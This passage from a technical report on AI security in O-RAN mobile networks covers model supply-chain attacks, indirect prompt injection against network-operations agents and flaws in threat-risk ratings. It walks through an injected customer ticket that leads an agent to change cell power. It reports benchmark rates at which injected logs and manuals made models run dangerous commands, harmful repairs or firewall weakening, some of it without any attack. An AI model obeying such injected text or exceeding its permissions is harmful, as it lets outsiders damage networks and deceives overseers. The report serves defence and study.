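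These checks would catch someone who altered the handover model between the vendor and the base station. They would not catch poisoned data, malicious learning code or a compromised library if the fault was there before the vendor signed the model. In Salmi and Bogucka's experiment, a backdoored model remained almost as accurate as a clean one on ordinary signals, so a vendor could test such a model, find nothing wrong and sign it.

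Neither the vendor's tests nor the operator's are designed to discover how a model responds to an unknown trigger. The vendor has to certify its own package, for which ETSI suggests vulnerability scans, static and dynamic software tests, and penetration tests. The operator then has to test the package for known vulnerabilities.

Signatures also suit models less well than ordinary software, because models change more often. Retraining a model or converting it to lower precision creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. If a model learns continuously while in use, its parameters will soon differ from the signed ones even when nobody has attacked it. An operator could sign saved versions at intervals, but would need some other reason to trust what the model had learnt in between.

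An attacker could also reinstall an old package that still has a valid signature. For example, if a vendor replaces a handover model after finding a backdoor in it, the old version can still be installed unless someone revokes the certificate or blocks that version. ETSI's O-RAN requirements make package signing mandatory but only recommend that applications have protection against such downgrades.

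### Bills of materials and vulnerability scans

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. Under ETSI's O-RAN requirements, vendors must supply one with every delivery, including patches, and protect it with a hash and a signature. It has to give each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies, along with the list's author and a timestamp. It must not list vulnerabilities, because such a list would soon be out of date. Instead, vendors and operators should regularly compare the components with public vulnerability databases.

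An SBOM is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a library version turns out to be malicious, the operator can look up which applications contain it. But the lookup can miss deeper dependencies, because vendors have to list only the top level of components for most software, and a second level for open-source software. If an xApp uses library A, which uses B, which uses C, C could be missing from the list.

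The minimum fields also describe software, so they don't require a vendor to name the datasets used to train a handover model or the pretrained model it started from. Newer versions of two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record this information, so the O-RAN ALLIANCE could require it without inventing a format. Even a complete list would only help people find known problems. ETSI notes that an SBOM gives no protection against unreported flaws, including those inserted deliberately.

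Klement and colleagues propose automating some of the checks. In their design, the operator submits each new xApp, rApp or network function to a pipeline that builds it and tests whether it works with the rest of the network. Their tool, ORCA, then matches the software's known vulnerabilities to a list of O-RAN threats and can reject the package. The pipeline deploys packages that pass and keeps monitoring them. Automation makes reviews faster and more consistent, but the matching depends on public vulnerability records, which are unlikely to include a backdoor in one vendor's handover model.

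The standards are still developing. The 2025 ETSI edition has no chapter on AI. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group now lists model integrity and secure data sourcing among its mandatory requirements, but says that protections for the supply chain and for accelerators need more specification.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented recent incident, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models, on 21 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), they stole access tokens for GitHub, a site for hosting and managing code, by exploiting a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that they used the tokens to push and approve malicious packages on PyPI and Docker.

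*The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) summarises the maintainers' account of an attack in which the attacker pointed the official release system at a lookalike code repository. The system then built, signed and published the malicious version, so the attacker didn't have to forge a signature. A customer who checked only the signature would presumably have accepted it.

The compromised release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, was on PyPI for about two hours. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, explain that the malware used Python startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. It could therefore steal credentials even when the Python program running on the computer never used LiteLLM, and it could load further code from the attacker.

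A similar attack followed in November 2026, when someone hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package on PyPI (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a program that also ran whenever Python started and looked for credentials to Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's automated build system.

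None of these incidents, including the malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, is known to have involved a telecom network. An operator could still have been affected. Ten days after the LiteLLM attack, Neely wrote that nobody knew how many systems had installed the bad version.

The incidents are strong evidence for the threat from third-party libraries and unsafe model files. They are much weaker evidence for the threat from poisoned models, because the attackers used ordinary malware and are not known to have changed what any model had learnt. NIST's 2025 taxonomy leaves out the kind of supply-chain attack that has the best evidence.

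A credential thief could still go on to tamper with a model. If a vendor trains its handover model on a server that has a compromised library and also holds the vendor's signing key, the attacker could steal the key, alter the model and sign the result. Keeping the key on separate hardware would make it harder to steal, but the LiteLLM case shows that an attacker may be able to make the legitimate release system sign for them. A vendor could also have a second person approve each release from a separate account.

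Operators and vendors can reduce their exposure by specifying the exact version and hash of every library, so that a build doesn't automatically download a new release. They can also wait a few days before adopting updates. Waiting would have avoided the LiteLLM release, but it also delays security fixes.

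## What do language models and agents add to the threats?

Attacking through a language model requires less access than attacking through a supplier, where the attacker has to compromise a product before the operator installs it. Anyone whose text reaches the model can try to give it instructions. The possible damage depends mostly on what the surrounding software lets the model do. An agent is software in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools, such as a log search or a command that changes a base station's settings.

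### What operators have deployed

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations* (Rokui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes uses of AI such as log analysis, fault diagnosis, automatic repair and assistants that answer engineers' questions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. ETSI's telecom report describes how operators can also have a language model sort trouble tickets or write configuration files.

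At least one operator already lets an agent act on a live network. Deutsche Telekom put its RAN Guardian Agent into service in Germany in November 2025 (Deutsche Telekom, 2026). The agent uses Google's Gemini models to monitor the radio network around large events, and in its first month it triggered more than 100 repair actions at Christmas markets. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company reports that managing a major event now takes about a minute instead of hours.

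Deutsche Telekom had also tested a broader system called MINDR by early 2026, and planned its first production releases for later that year. In MINDR, several agents diagnose faults across the radio, transport and core networks. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the company's work with OpenAI, which includes network automation, had moved from pilot to production by July. Vendors are also building agents into their products. Nokia and Google Cloud are releasing six in stages over 2026 and 2027 (de Looper, 2026, *Nokia, Google Cloud put Gemini agents in network ops*).

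Deutsche Telekom intends to keep human approval for critical changes as it automates more of its network, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). That seems prudent given current research. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 sources, found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

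### From a customer's ticket to a changed cell

Suppose a customer reports slow data at home through an operator's website. Below the complaint, the customer adds a paragraph that looks like a note from the operator's staff and falsely states that a manager has approved an urgent reduction in a nearby cell's power. The AI agent that handles the ticket can fetch logs, search repair manuals and change cell settings.

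This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker never talks to the model directly, but leaves instructions in something the model will read.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The website stores the customer's text in a ticket | Input separation: remove outsiders' text if the agent can work without it |
| Reading | The agent combines its task and the ticket in one prompt | Input separation: mark the ticket as untrusted |
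| Choice | The model selects the tool that changes cell settings | Permissions: give that tool only to agents that need it |
| Check | The agent's software receives the requested change | Permissions: refuse changes that don't match an approval record |
| Review | An engineer sees the request and the model's reasons | Human approval: confirm the manager's decision outside the ticket |
| Execution | The cell lowers its power | Nothing, but automatic reversal could limit the damage |

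Removing outsiders' text works better for logs than for tickets, because a log entry about a failed login is still useful without the name the visitor typed, while a complaint is useless without the customer's words. Marking the text as untrusted keeps the information, but the model may still follow instructions in it. The two permission checks are more reliable because they work even if the false note completely misleads the model.

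Logs can carry injected text too. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes how an outsider can send a web application requests that cause errors, so that its logs record text from those requests. Enough errors also raise an alarm, which prompts the agent to read the logs. A phone has fewer opportunities to inject text through radio signalling, which is mostly codes and numbers. But *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) concedes that system logs, vendors' interfaces and device metadata could all carry injected text.

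### Experiments on network and cloud agents

The most direct test for networks is *NetInjectBench*. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) gave agents 130 invented situations, each with an engineer's request and a piece of text such as a ticket, alert, log or manual extract. In 40 cases the text was harmless. Another 40 contained obvious attacks, such as an order to ignore policy, and 40 more contained plausible ones, such as a false approval or a fake update to a manual. The last ten contained genuine, approved changes that the agent was supposed to make.

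The agent could choose one of six simulated tools. Four did low-risk tasks, such as fetching logs or opening a ticket. The other two revealed the network's internal layout and changed its configuration. Shayoni and colleagues tested three small language models in every situation and counted how often the attacks led to an unsafe action.

| Protection | Obvious attacks | Plausible attacks |
|---|---|---|
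| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| The same, with a reminder after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Marks around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by the same model, without the text | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% |

The second check still failed in 10 percent of attacks overall. That is a high rate if an attacker can keep trying. If each ticket had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

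$$1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that resists one false approval may resist similar ones. Even so, a protection that usually works is weak when an attacker who fails can try again just by submitting another complaint form.

Banning configuration changes also blocked every genuine change, and it didn't stop attacks that made the agent reveal the network's layout. The check against approval records avoided both problems by allowing a change only if the tool, device, settings and maintenance window matched a record that the attacker couldn't edit, and by restricting access to the layout.

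The check got a perfect score because none of the attacks came with a valid approval record, so any correctly written rule would have refused the changes. The result shows that the rule doesn't interfere with useful work, but not that an operator's records are accurate or secure. The test was also limited to small models from 2024 or earlier, and each agent took only one action. Safety instructions helped some models much more than others. With instructions in the prompt, one model still took unsafe actions in 64 percent of attacks and another in only 4 percent.

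Larger models don't reliably resist injection either. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models on cloud-computing logs. The agent could issue commands to investigate and fix faults, but the test software intercepted them instead of executing them. Shah wrote 32 attacks and ten harmless logs, and ran each five times per model.

| Model | Ran the injected command | Ran any dangerous command during an attack | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless log |
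|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus ran dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as during attacks. Much of its risk therefore came from being too ready to act. Claude Sonnet never copied an injected command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of attacks and never did so after harmless logs, so the attacks probably still influenced it. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not validate the method, so these rates are approximate.

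Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything reduced how often they ran the injected command (first column) to below 2 percent for every model except Llama, which still ran it 30 percent of the time. Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, though both detected the same instructions when they appeared outside a log.

Pasquini and colleagues tested a subtler attack on agents that repair cloud applications. Their injected text offered a false but believable explanation for the errors and a harmful repair to match, such as going back to a software version with a known weakness, without giving the model an order. Across 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents chose the attacker's repair 90 percent of the time. Ten standard injection texts never worked, and the agent often recognised them as hostile.

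*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) also found direct orders ineffective against a small OpenAI model that analysed security logs. The obvious attacks in *NetInjectBench* probably did better because the models tested there were weaker. An operator that tests its agent only with direct orders could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

Pasquini and colleagues propose replacing each piece of outsiders' text in a log with a neutral label, which stopped all their attacks. This defence depends on finding every field that an outsider can fill, so a new software release could add one that it misses. It also wouldn't suit the ticket example, where the agent needs the customer's words.

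Human approval has a different weakness. In these experiments, agents supported the false diagnosis with true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who reads only the agent's explanation would find the diagnosis more convincing because of these details. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so it is unclear how many would notice that the diagnosis was false.

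### Configurations, documents, tools and other agents

An agent can weaken a network's security even without an attack. Suppose a firewall blocks a monitoring server, and the agent fixes this with a rule that admits traffic from every address. The rule is valid and monitoring works again, but the rule also exposes the network to outside traffic. A test that checks only whether monitoring works would pass the new configuration.

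The survey by Bilal and colleagues suggests that there is little evidence on how often this happens in operators' networks. The experiments by Pasquini and colleagues show that attackers can cause it deliberately. One of their three harmful repairs weakened a security setting, for example by removing encryption from health checks, and it succeeded in 88 percent of trials. Networks have an advantage because engineers already have tools that calculate which machines a configuration would allow to communicate, and an operator can require an agent's changes to pass these checks. Bilal and colleagues add that switching to a safe configuration can still cause an outage.

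Agents often search a library of manuals and past incidents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Someone who can edit the library can plant false instructions. A poisoned manual page could do more harm than a poisoned ticket, because the agent may use it for every similar fault until someone corrects it. *NetInjectBench* includes fake manual updates and knowledge-base entries among its plausible attacks. Unlike training-time data poisoning, this kind of attack can work without changing the model's parameters, in which case removing the page ends it.

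Attackers can also hide instructions in the descriptions of what tools do, which the model reads. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested this on a general system of six agents, not one built for networks. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those in messages between agents. Attacks that spread from one agent to others succeeded 28 percent of the time but did the most harm, because one compromised agent could disrupt the whole system.

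Agents can also pass on mistakes that no attacker caused. According to a Deutsche Telekom (2026) factsheet, MINDR's agents check one another's proposed causes of a fault to reduce false alarms. This should help when the agents use different evidence. If they all rely on the same misleading log, they may all reach the same wrong answer.

### How the taxonomies have responded

The generative AI branch of NIST's taxonomy classifies the ticket attack as indirect prompt injection, and the 2025 edition added a section on the security of agents. The classes describe how the attacker reaches the model and what the attacker wants. They barely cover the tools the model can use, although those tools determine whether an injected ticket produces a misleading summary or weakens the signal for a whole street.

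The O-RAN ALLIANCE's catalogue is less useful here. Version 5.00 has no AI family for prompt injection and classes no AI threat as elevation of privilege. Yet the ticket attack fits that category well, because a customer with permission only to file a complaint gets a cell's settings changed.

Cisco's framework goes into more detail on agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, with separate lists for supply chains and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. The false note in the ticket would presumably come under goal hijacking. A forged message between two agents, or an altered tool call, would come under communication compromise. An operator could use these categories to plan tests of a system like MINDR, but the framework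 covers AI in general and doesn't identify which network components are at risk.

Each technique is listed under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique can serve several. This keeps the identifiers tidy, but someone who looks up only one objective may miss relevant attacks.

Chang and colleagues also compare their framework, developed at Cisco, with others on seven points, such as coverage of agents and supply chains. Cisco's gets "yes" on all seven, while NIST's, MITRE's and OWASP's get one "yes" each. A vendor's rating of its own work deserves some scepticism, and some of these ratings are doubtful. They give NIST the top rating for covering the life cycle, although NIST has no stage for delivering a model. They rate MITRE ATLAS as not covering systems of agents and tools, but much of MITRE's recent work has been on agents, so that rating is probably out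 of date.

The Internet-Drafts focus more on running a network. Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, points out that existing access controls were designed for people and predictable software. They work poorly when an agent creates helpers during a task and passes its permissions on to them. Wu also describes failures in which every agent acts correctly by its own plan but the combined result is catastrophic. For example, one agent might switch off a quiet cell to save energy just as another moves traffic to that cell from a crowded neighbour.

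Wu argues that fixed rules can't reliably constrain agents, and a companion requirements draft from the IETF (2026) similarly criticises safeguards that assume engineers can define every failure in advance. A fixed rule did work perfectly in *NetInjectBench*, but it judged each change separately. It would stop the change in the ticket example, and it would allow both actions in the energy example if each had a valid approval. An operator needs such rules, and also a way to notice harmful combinations of actions, stop the agents and undo what they have done. According to Wu, no standard protocol exists for stopping agents or undoing their work.

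Other drafts deal with parts of the problem:

- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, warn that a request can lose its limits or change its meaning as it passes through several agents.
- Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, propose workflows that enforce human oversight.
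- A draft on agent security from the IETF (2026) puts a master agent in charge of credentials and security policy, which would also make that agent the most valuable target.

None of these drafts is a standard. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

### Where an agent's permissions fit

A scheme that sorts attacks by data, model and deployment would put the false ticket under deployment, next to evasion, because the attacker changes neither the training data nor the model. It would classify an identical ticket that reached a read-only assistant the same way. The two cases differ only in what the agent is allowed to do, and the deployment category is too broad to show that difference.

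Security engineers have long called this kind of problem a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. The fault is in how the system grants authority, so training a better model can make the problem rarer but can't remove it. Harm without an attacker is even harder to classify. A taxonomy of attacks has no entry for cases like Llama running dangerous commands after reading harmless logs.

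Adding a separate column for permissions would help. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's level of autonomy in a form that would suit it:

$$A_k=(R_k,\ W_k,\ C_k)$$

In this simplified notation, $A_k$ is autonomy level $k$, $R_k$ is the set of tools that only retrieve information, $W_k$ is the set that can change something, and $C_k$ is the set of checks that the agent can't bypass. An agent that sorts tickets might have one tool for reading them and one for assigning them to a team. A repair agent would also have the tool that changes cell settings, with the approval record as a check. A reviewer could then quickly see why a false note that is a nuisance when the ticket-sorting agent reads it is dangerous when the repair agent does.

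When agents work together, the reviewer would have to fill in this column for the whole group. Suppose one agent can see the network's internal layout but can't contact customers, while another can reply to customers but can't see the layout. Each looks safe alone, but if they can exchange messages, a customer's ticket could cause the second agent to ask the first for the layout and include it in the reply.

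## How are the threats ranked, and how sound is the ranking?

The O-RAN ALLIANCE gives each threat in its report a risk level so that operators can decide which to deal with first. In version 5.00, it rates 17 of the 37 AI threats as high risk and the other 20 as medium risk. Its reasons are brief and often don't explain why similar threats get different levels.

### Severity times likelihood

The O-RAN ALLIANCE rates the severity and the likelihood of each threat as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and multiplies the two numbers. A result of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 means medium risk, and 6 or 9 means high risk.

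Each kind of harm has its own severity scale. For integrity, severity is low if the effect is barely noticeable, medium if some functions or outputs change, and high if the system's normal functioning changes completely. For availability, it is low if the interruption lasts minutes or hours and high if it lasts days or weeks. Other scales cover privacy, confidentiality and the number of radio units affected.

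Likelihood has five factors, although the text accompanying the table mentions only four:

- where an attack can start, which is high for the internet or another untrusted network, medium if the attacker needs direct access to the target, and low if the attacker needs an administrator's privileges
- how many interfaces the system exposes
- whether O-RAN specifications already require controls against the threat
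- "zero trust", the assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network
- how well the open-source and commercial components are maintained

The method has no rule for combining these factors. For example, one entry outside the AI part concerns attacks from the internet that exploit weak authentication, and another concerns weak authentication and authorisation in general. Both are rated high for where the attack can start and medium for existing controls, but the first gets a medium likelihood and the second a high one. The O-RAN ALLIANCE partly explains the difference by noting that the first attack takes several steps, but the number of steps isn't one of the five factors.

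For example, the O-RAN ALLIANCE rates black-box data poisoning (DP-01) as high risk. This threat would include an attacker feeding false load reports to a model that decides when to switch cells off. The O-RAN ALLIANCE rates its severity as high (3) because the attack would cause a "major change in normal AI/ML functioning", and its likelihood as medium (2) because the attack "needs sophistication to execute". Multiplying the two gives a risk score of 6.

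### Thirty-seven high severities

Every AI threat in version 5.00 has high severity and either low or medium likelihood. Each threat therefore scores 3 or 6, and the ranking depends only on likelihood.

| Family | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | 0 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 3 | 0 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 0 |
| Model stealing | 0 | 3 |
| Model inversion | 1 | 1 |
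| Supply chain | 1 | 5 |
| Output integrity | 2 | 0 |
| Model poisoning | 3 | 1 |
| Model skewing | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer learning | 1 | 3 |
| Energy-latency | 0 | 3 |
| Evasion | 1 | 0 |

Some of these severities are hard to reconcile with the published scales. A "major change" in how one model works is not a complete change in how the system works. Poisoning a handover model so that it makes poor choices in a few cells, for example, would better fit "some functions or outputs change", which is medium severity.

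Membership inference also looks rated too high. The privacy scale reserves high severity for especially sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, and gives medium severity to data that only identifies a subscriber. Learning that a certain phone had used a certain cell would usually be medium, unless the cell served somewhere like a hospital. Medium severity would lower the score from 6 to 4 and the risk from high to medium.

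High severity is easier to defend for model stealing, because the confidentiality scale explicitly includes trade secrets and intellectual property.

Some of the explanations seem to belong to other entries. For white-box model inversion, which reveals training data, the stated effect on confidentiality is a major change in how the AI functions. For malicious federated updates, the stated effect on integrity is the disclosure of valuable information. These look like copying errors and suggest that nobody checked the ratings against one another.

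The O-RAN ALLIANCE warns that severity depends strongly on the use and the deployment, and tells operators to do their own analysis for each use. An operator that relies on the ratings without this analysis learns nothing from the severity column.

### Similar threats, different ratings

IM-1 covers an attacker who controls part of the training data "by inserting or modifying training samples". Its likelihood is low, so its risk is medium. DP-01 covers an attacker who injects poisoned training data through a compromised data source, and its risk is high. The stated reason for the difference is that IM-1 needs "high sophistication" and DP-01 needs only "sophistication".

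That can't be right if the descriptions are taken at face value. Injecting poisoned records is one way of inserting training samples, so every DP-01 attack is also an IM-1 attack. A broad class of events can't be less likely than a narrower class inside it:

$$P(\text{IM-1})\ge P(\text{DP-01})$$

IM-1 lists weaknesses in data sources among its vulnerabilities, so it covers control of one data source as well as control of the training database, which is harder to get.

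The ratings for attacks on live inputs have the same fault. IM-2, which covers changing a deployed model's inputs to create adversarial examples or trigger a backdoor, is rated medium risk. EV-01, which covers evasion by an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, is rated high risk. The only stated difference is "high sophistication" against "sophistication". An attacker can trigger a backdoor only if someone planted it earlier, which could justify a low likelihood for that part of IM-2. But IM-2 also covers ordinary evasion, which is common, and including a rarer attack doesn't lower the category's overall likelihood.

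The O-RAN ALLIANCE gives sophistication as the reason for its likelihood ratings of 35 of the 37 AI threats. It bases the other two ratings, both for tampering with a model's output, on the controls that O-RAN specifications already require. It classifies sophistication under the factor for where an attack can start, but its own table defines that factor by access. Applying that definition would change the order considerably. Editing a model's parameter file (MP-01) would normally require elevated privileges, so its likelihood should be low, but it is rated medium. A phone's owner can send false reports to a live model from outside the network (IM-2), so the likelihood should be high on this factor, but it is rated low.

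Skill affects likelihood, because a phone's owner who can send false reports may still not know which ones would work. Skill needs its own factor, with each level defined. The skill an attack requires also changes over time, since an attack that took an expert months to invent may take a student an afternoon once the code is public.

The attacker's knowledge also affects the ratings inconsistently. Black-box and white-box data poisoning are rated equally likely, although the white-box attacker has to know the algorithm and its settings. White-box model inversion, however, is rated less likely than black-box model inversion. The ratings also don't follow the experimental evidence. Membership inference is rated more likely than model stealing, although the evidence on network data is stronger for model stealing because Gajjar and colleagues made copies of models.

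A bigger problem is that the ratings conflict with the zero-trust factor. The O-RAN ALLIANCE says likelihood should be medium "at a minimum" because an attacker may already be inside, yet 20 of the 37 AI threats are rated low. If the minimum applied to them, all 37 would score at least 6 and count as high risk. The ratings would then be consistent but useless for deciding which threats to address first.

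None of this is peculiar to AI. Klement and colleagues describe vulnerability assessment in O-RAN as often manual and subjective, with inconsistent results.

The counts here apply only to version 5.00. The O-RAN ALLIANCE says the new evasion threats in version 8.00 come with their own risk assessments. Its security group had called its existing analysis "initial" and planned to revise it to reflect newer requirements. The alliance says the revised method in version 9.00 captures residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite the relevant security requirements. Residual risk is sensible to measure, but a requirement reduces it only where vendors have implemented the requirement and it works. Otherwise a threat could move down the ranking because a requirement was added to the specification, even if the actual risk had not fallen.

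### Scoring an attack on a particular model

Habler and colleagues propose a method that rates attacks for one use of AI, one deployment and one kind of attacker at a time. It has eight steps:

1. Describe what the model is for.
2. Choose one of five deployment scenarios, which differ in where the model is trained and run, and one of six kinds of attacker.
3. Rate the impact of seven threats, such as evasion and model extraction, on this use.
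4. Answer questions about what the attacker can do and know. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1.
5. Look up which capabilities each attack technique requires, and how effective it has been in published research. This table is the same for every use.
6. Calculate the risk of each technique.
7. Sort the techniques by risk.
8. Choose defences against the highest ones that the deployment can support.

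In simplified notation, the calculation is

$$R=E\times I\times L,\qquad L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k s_k$$

Here $E$ is the technique's effectiveness and $I$ is the impact. The likelihood $L$ is an average over the $n$ capabilities the technique requires, where $s_k$ is the attacker's score for capability $k$ and $r_k$ is how strongly the technique depends on it.

The paper's worked example is traffic steering, with malicious phones as the attacker. Falsifying measurements is rated "easy", which counts as 0.8. Manipulating the training data is "very easy", because the network keeps retraining on data from phones that anyone can buy. Changing the labels is "very hard", because expert rules assign them. White-box poisoning, in which the attacker uses the model's gradients to work out the most harmful training records, has the highest risk score, 7.90. Its effectiveness is 1, and its impact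 is "very high" because the model could go wrong for every phone. The paper's main text doesn't give a number for "very high", but if it counts as 10, the likelihood must be 0.79.

That likelihood is surprisingly high for an attack by a phone. In Habler and colleagues' threat model, an attacker controlling a phone knows only the model's general task, but white-box poisoning requires detailed knowledge of the model and its training data. They justify the score on the grounds that O-RAN is open, so an attacker may be able to download the model. But they also assume that the operator retrains the model continuously, so its parameters would soon differ from those of any public copy.

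The averaging makes this worse, because strength in one capability compensates for the complete lack of another. Suppose an attack needs three capabilities and the attacker scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The average is 0.6, although the attack is impossible. Taking the lowest score would correctly give 0. Averaging can even make an attack look more likely when it becomes harder. An attack that needs one capability, scored 0.4, gets a likelihood of 0.4. If it also needs a second capability, scored 0.8, the likelihood rises to 0.6.

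The impact ratings are more useful. They separate threats that the O-RAN catalogue treats as equally severe.

| Threat | Risk in O-RAN version 5.00 | Impact on traffic steering, per Habler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | High | Very high |
| Slowing the model down | Medium | High |
| Evasion | High | Medium |
| Recovering training data | High or medium | Medium |
| Membership inference | High | Low |
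| Model stealing | Medium | Very low |

The columns measure different things, since risk also includes likelihood. Still, an operator might reasonably ask why membership inference should rank above an attack that slows down a model that has to respond within a second. The answer could be different for a model trained on customers' complaints, and this method would allow for that.

A score of 7.90 is much less precise than it looks, because it depends on someone deciding that "easy" means 0.8, and another team could choose 0.6. An operator could try several plausible values and see whether the order changes. If white-box poisoning stays at the top only when the attacker is assumed to know the model's parameters, the operator knows to check that assumption. The method's main advantage over a one-word likelihood rating is that a reader who disagrees can find the answer that caused the disagreement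 and change it.

### What could a likelihood rest on?

Neither method uses data on how often attacks happen. The probability that an attacker causes harm over some period can be broken down roughly as

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{access}\mid\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{access})$$

Published experiments mostly measure how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has access. Chiejina and colleagues made a jamming detector fail almost every time, but they gave the attacker permission to overwrite the detector's inputs. If only one attempt in 50 gained that permission, at most 2 percent of attempts would succeed. An operator can investigate how easily attackers could gain access by auditing permissions and hiring people to try to break in. Estimating how often attackers will try is harder, but incident records should help.

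There are few relevant records. MITRE ATLAS had about 57 case studies in May 2026, but some are exercises in which researchers tested a system, not real attacks. In two early exercises that come fairly close to networks, researchers at Palo Alto Networks evaded a model that detects malware's control traffic and another that detects domain names generated by botnets. Neither model controlled a mobile network. The AI Incident Database has more than a thousand entries, but most concern harm done with or by AI, such as faked voices and self-driving car accidents, rather than attacks on a model. The real poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

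Surveys suggest that many organisations would struggle to notice an attack. Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Those interviews are six years old and covered many industries. The closest equivalent for mobile networks is the interviews by Apruzzese and colleagues. Operators accepted that attacks were feasible, but that doesn't show how often attacks happen.

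The lack of network cases does not show that attacks are rare. Many of the models are still prototypes, so attackers have had few targets. When a deployed model goes wrong, the symptoms are dropped calls or overloaded cells, which have many ordinary causes. Operators also have commercial reasons to keep an attack quiet.

Official outage reports can misclassify or miss attacks on AI systems. European operators have to report significant incidents, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, groups them into system failures, human errors, natural phenomena and malicious actions. If a poisoned model switched off cells and nobody discovered the poisoning, the outage would probably count as a system failure. An attack that only made service slightly worse might not be serious enough to report.

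A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are no reported attacks in $n$ years of operation, adding up the years across all operators, and that a fraction $d$ of attacks are both detected and reported. The yearly attack rate that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is about

$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

With 100 operator-years and perfect reporting, the limit is 0.03, or about one attack per operator every 33 years. If only one attack in ten is detected and reported, the limit is 0.3, or about one every three years. The record is the same in both cases, so most of the uncertainty comes from the unknown value of $d$.

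Version 5.00 makes little use of incident evidence, even where it exists. It gives malicious or vulnerable third-party libraries in AI systems (SC-06) a low likelihood, on the grounds that an attack needs high sophistication. Attackers had already reached PyTorch users this way in 2022, two years before the O-RAN ALLIANCE completed that version, and attackers reached LiteLLM users the same way in 2026. Libraries in AI systems are no safer than those in other software, yet an entry outside the document's AI part gives a high likelihood to developers using vulnerable components and untrusted libraries. The reason given there is that researchers have already found several vulnerabilities in open-source software. In February 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE changed both the impact and the likelihood of SC-06 in its separate study of AI security, though its announcement doesn't give the new values.

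## How does a listed threat become a requirement and a test?

After a threat is rated high risk, someone still has to turn it into a rule that vendors can follow and testers can check. In O-RAN, this takes several documents. A requirement states what a product has to achieve, a security control specifies a mechanism for achieving it, and a test case describes how a laboratory should check that mechanism. Certification then lets an operator rely on the laboratory's result instead of repeating the test.

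### Data poisoning in O-RAN's documents

In black-box data poisoning (DP-01), an attacker feeds bad training data to a model through a compromised source. In T-IMG-01, a more traditional threat, an attacker inserts malicious code into a software image that the network will later run. The O-RAN ALLIANCE rates both as high risk in version 5.00 of its threat report, whose risk table has a column for the requirements that address each threat. The comparison here adds the relevant tests from ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), which republishes an older O-RAN version.

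| Step | Malicious code in a software image | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
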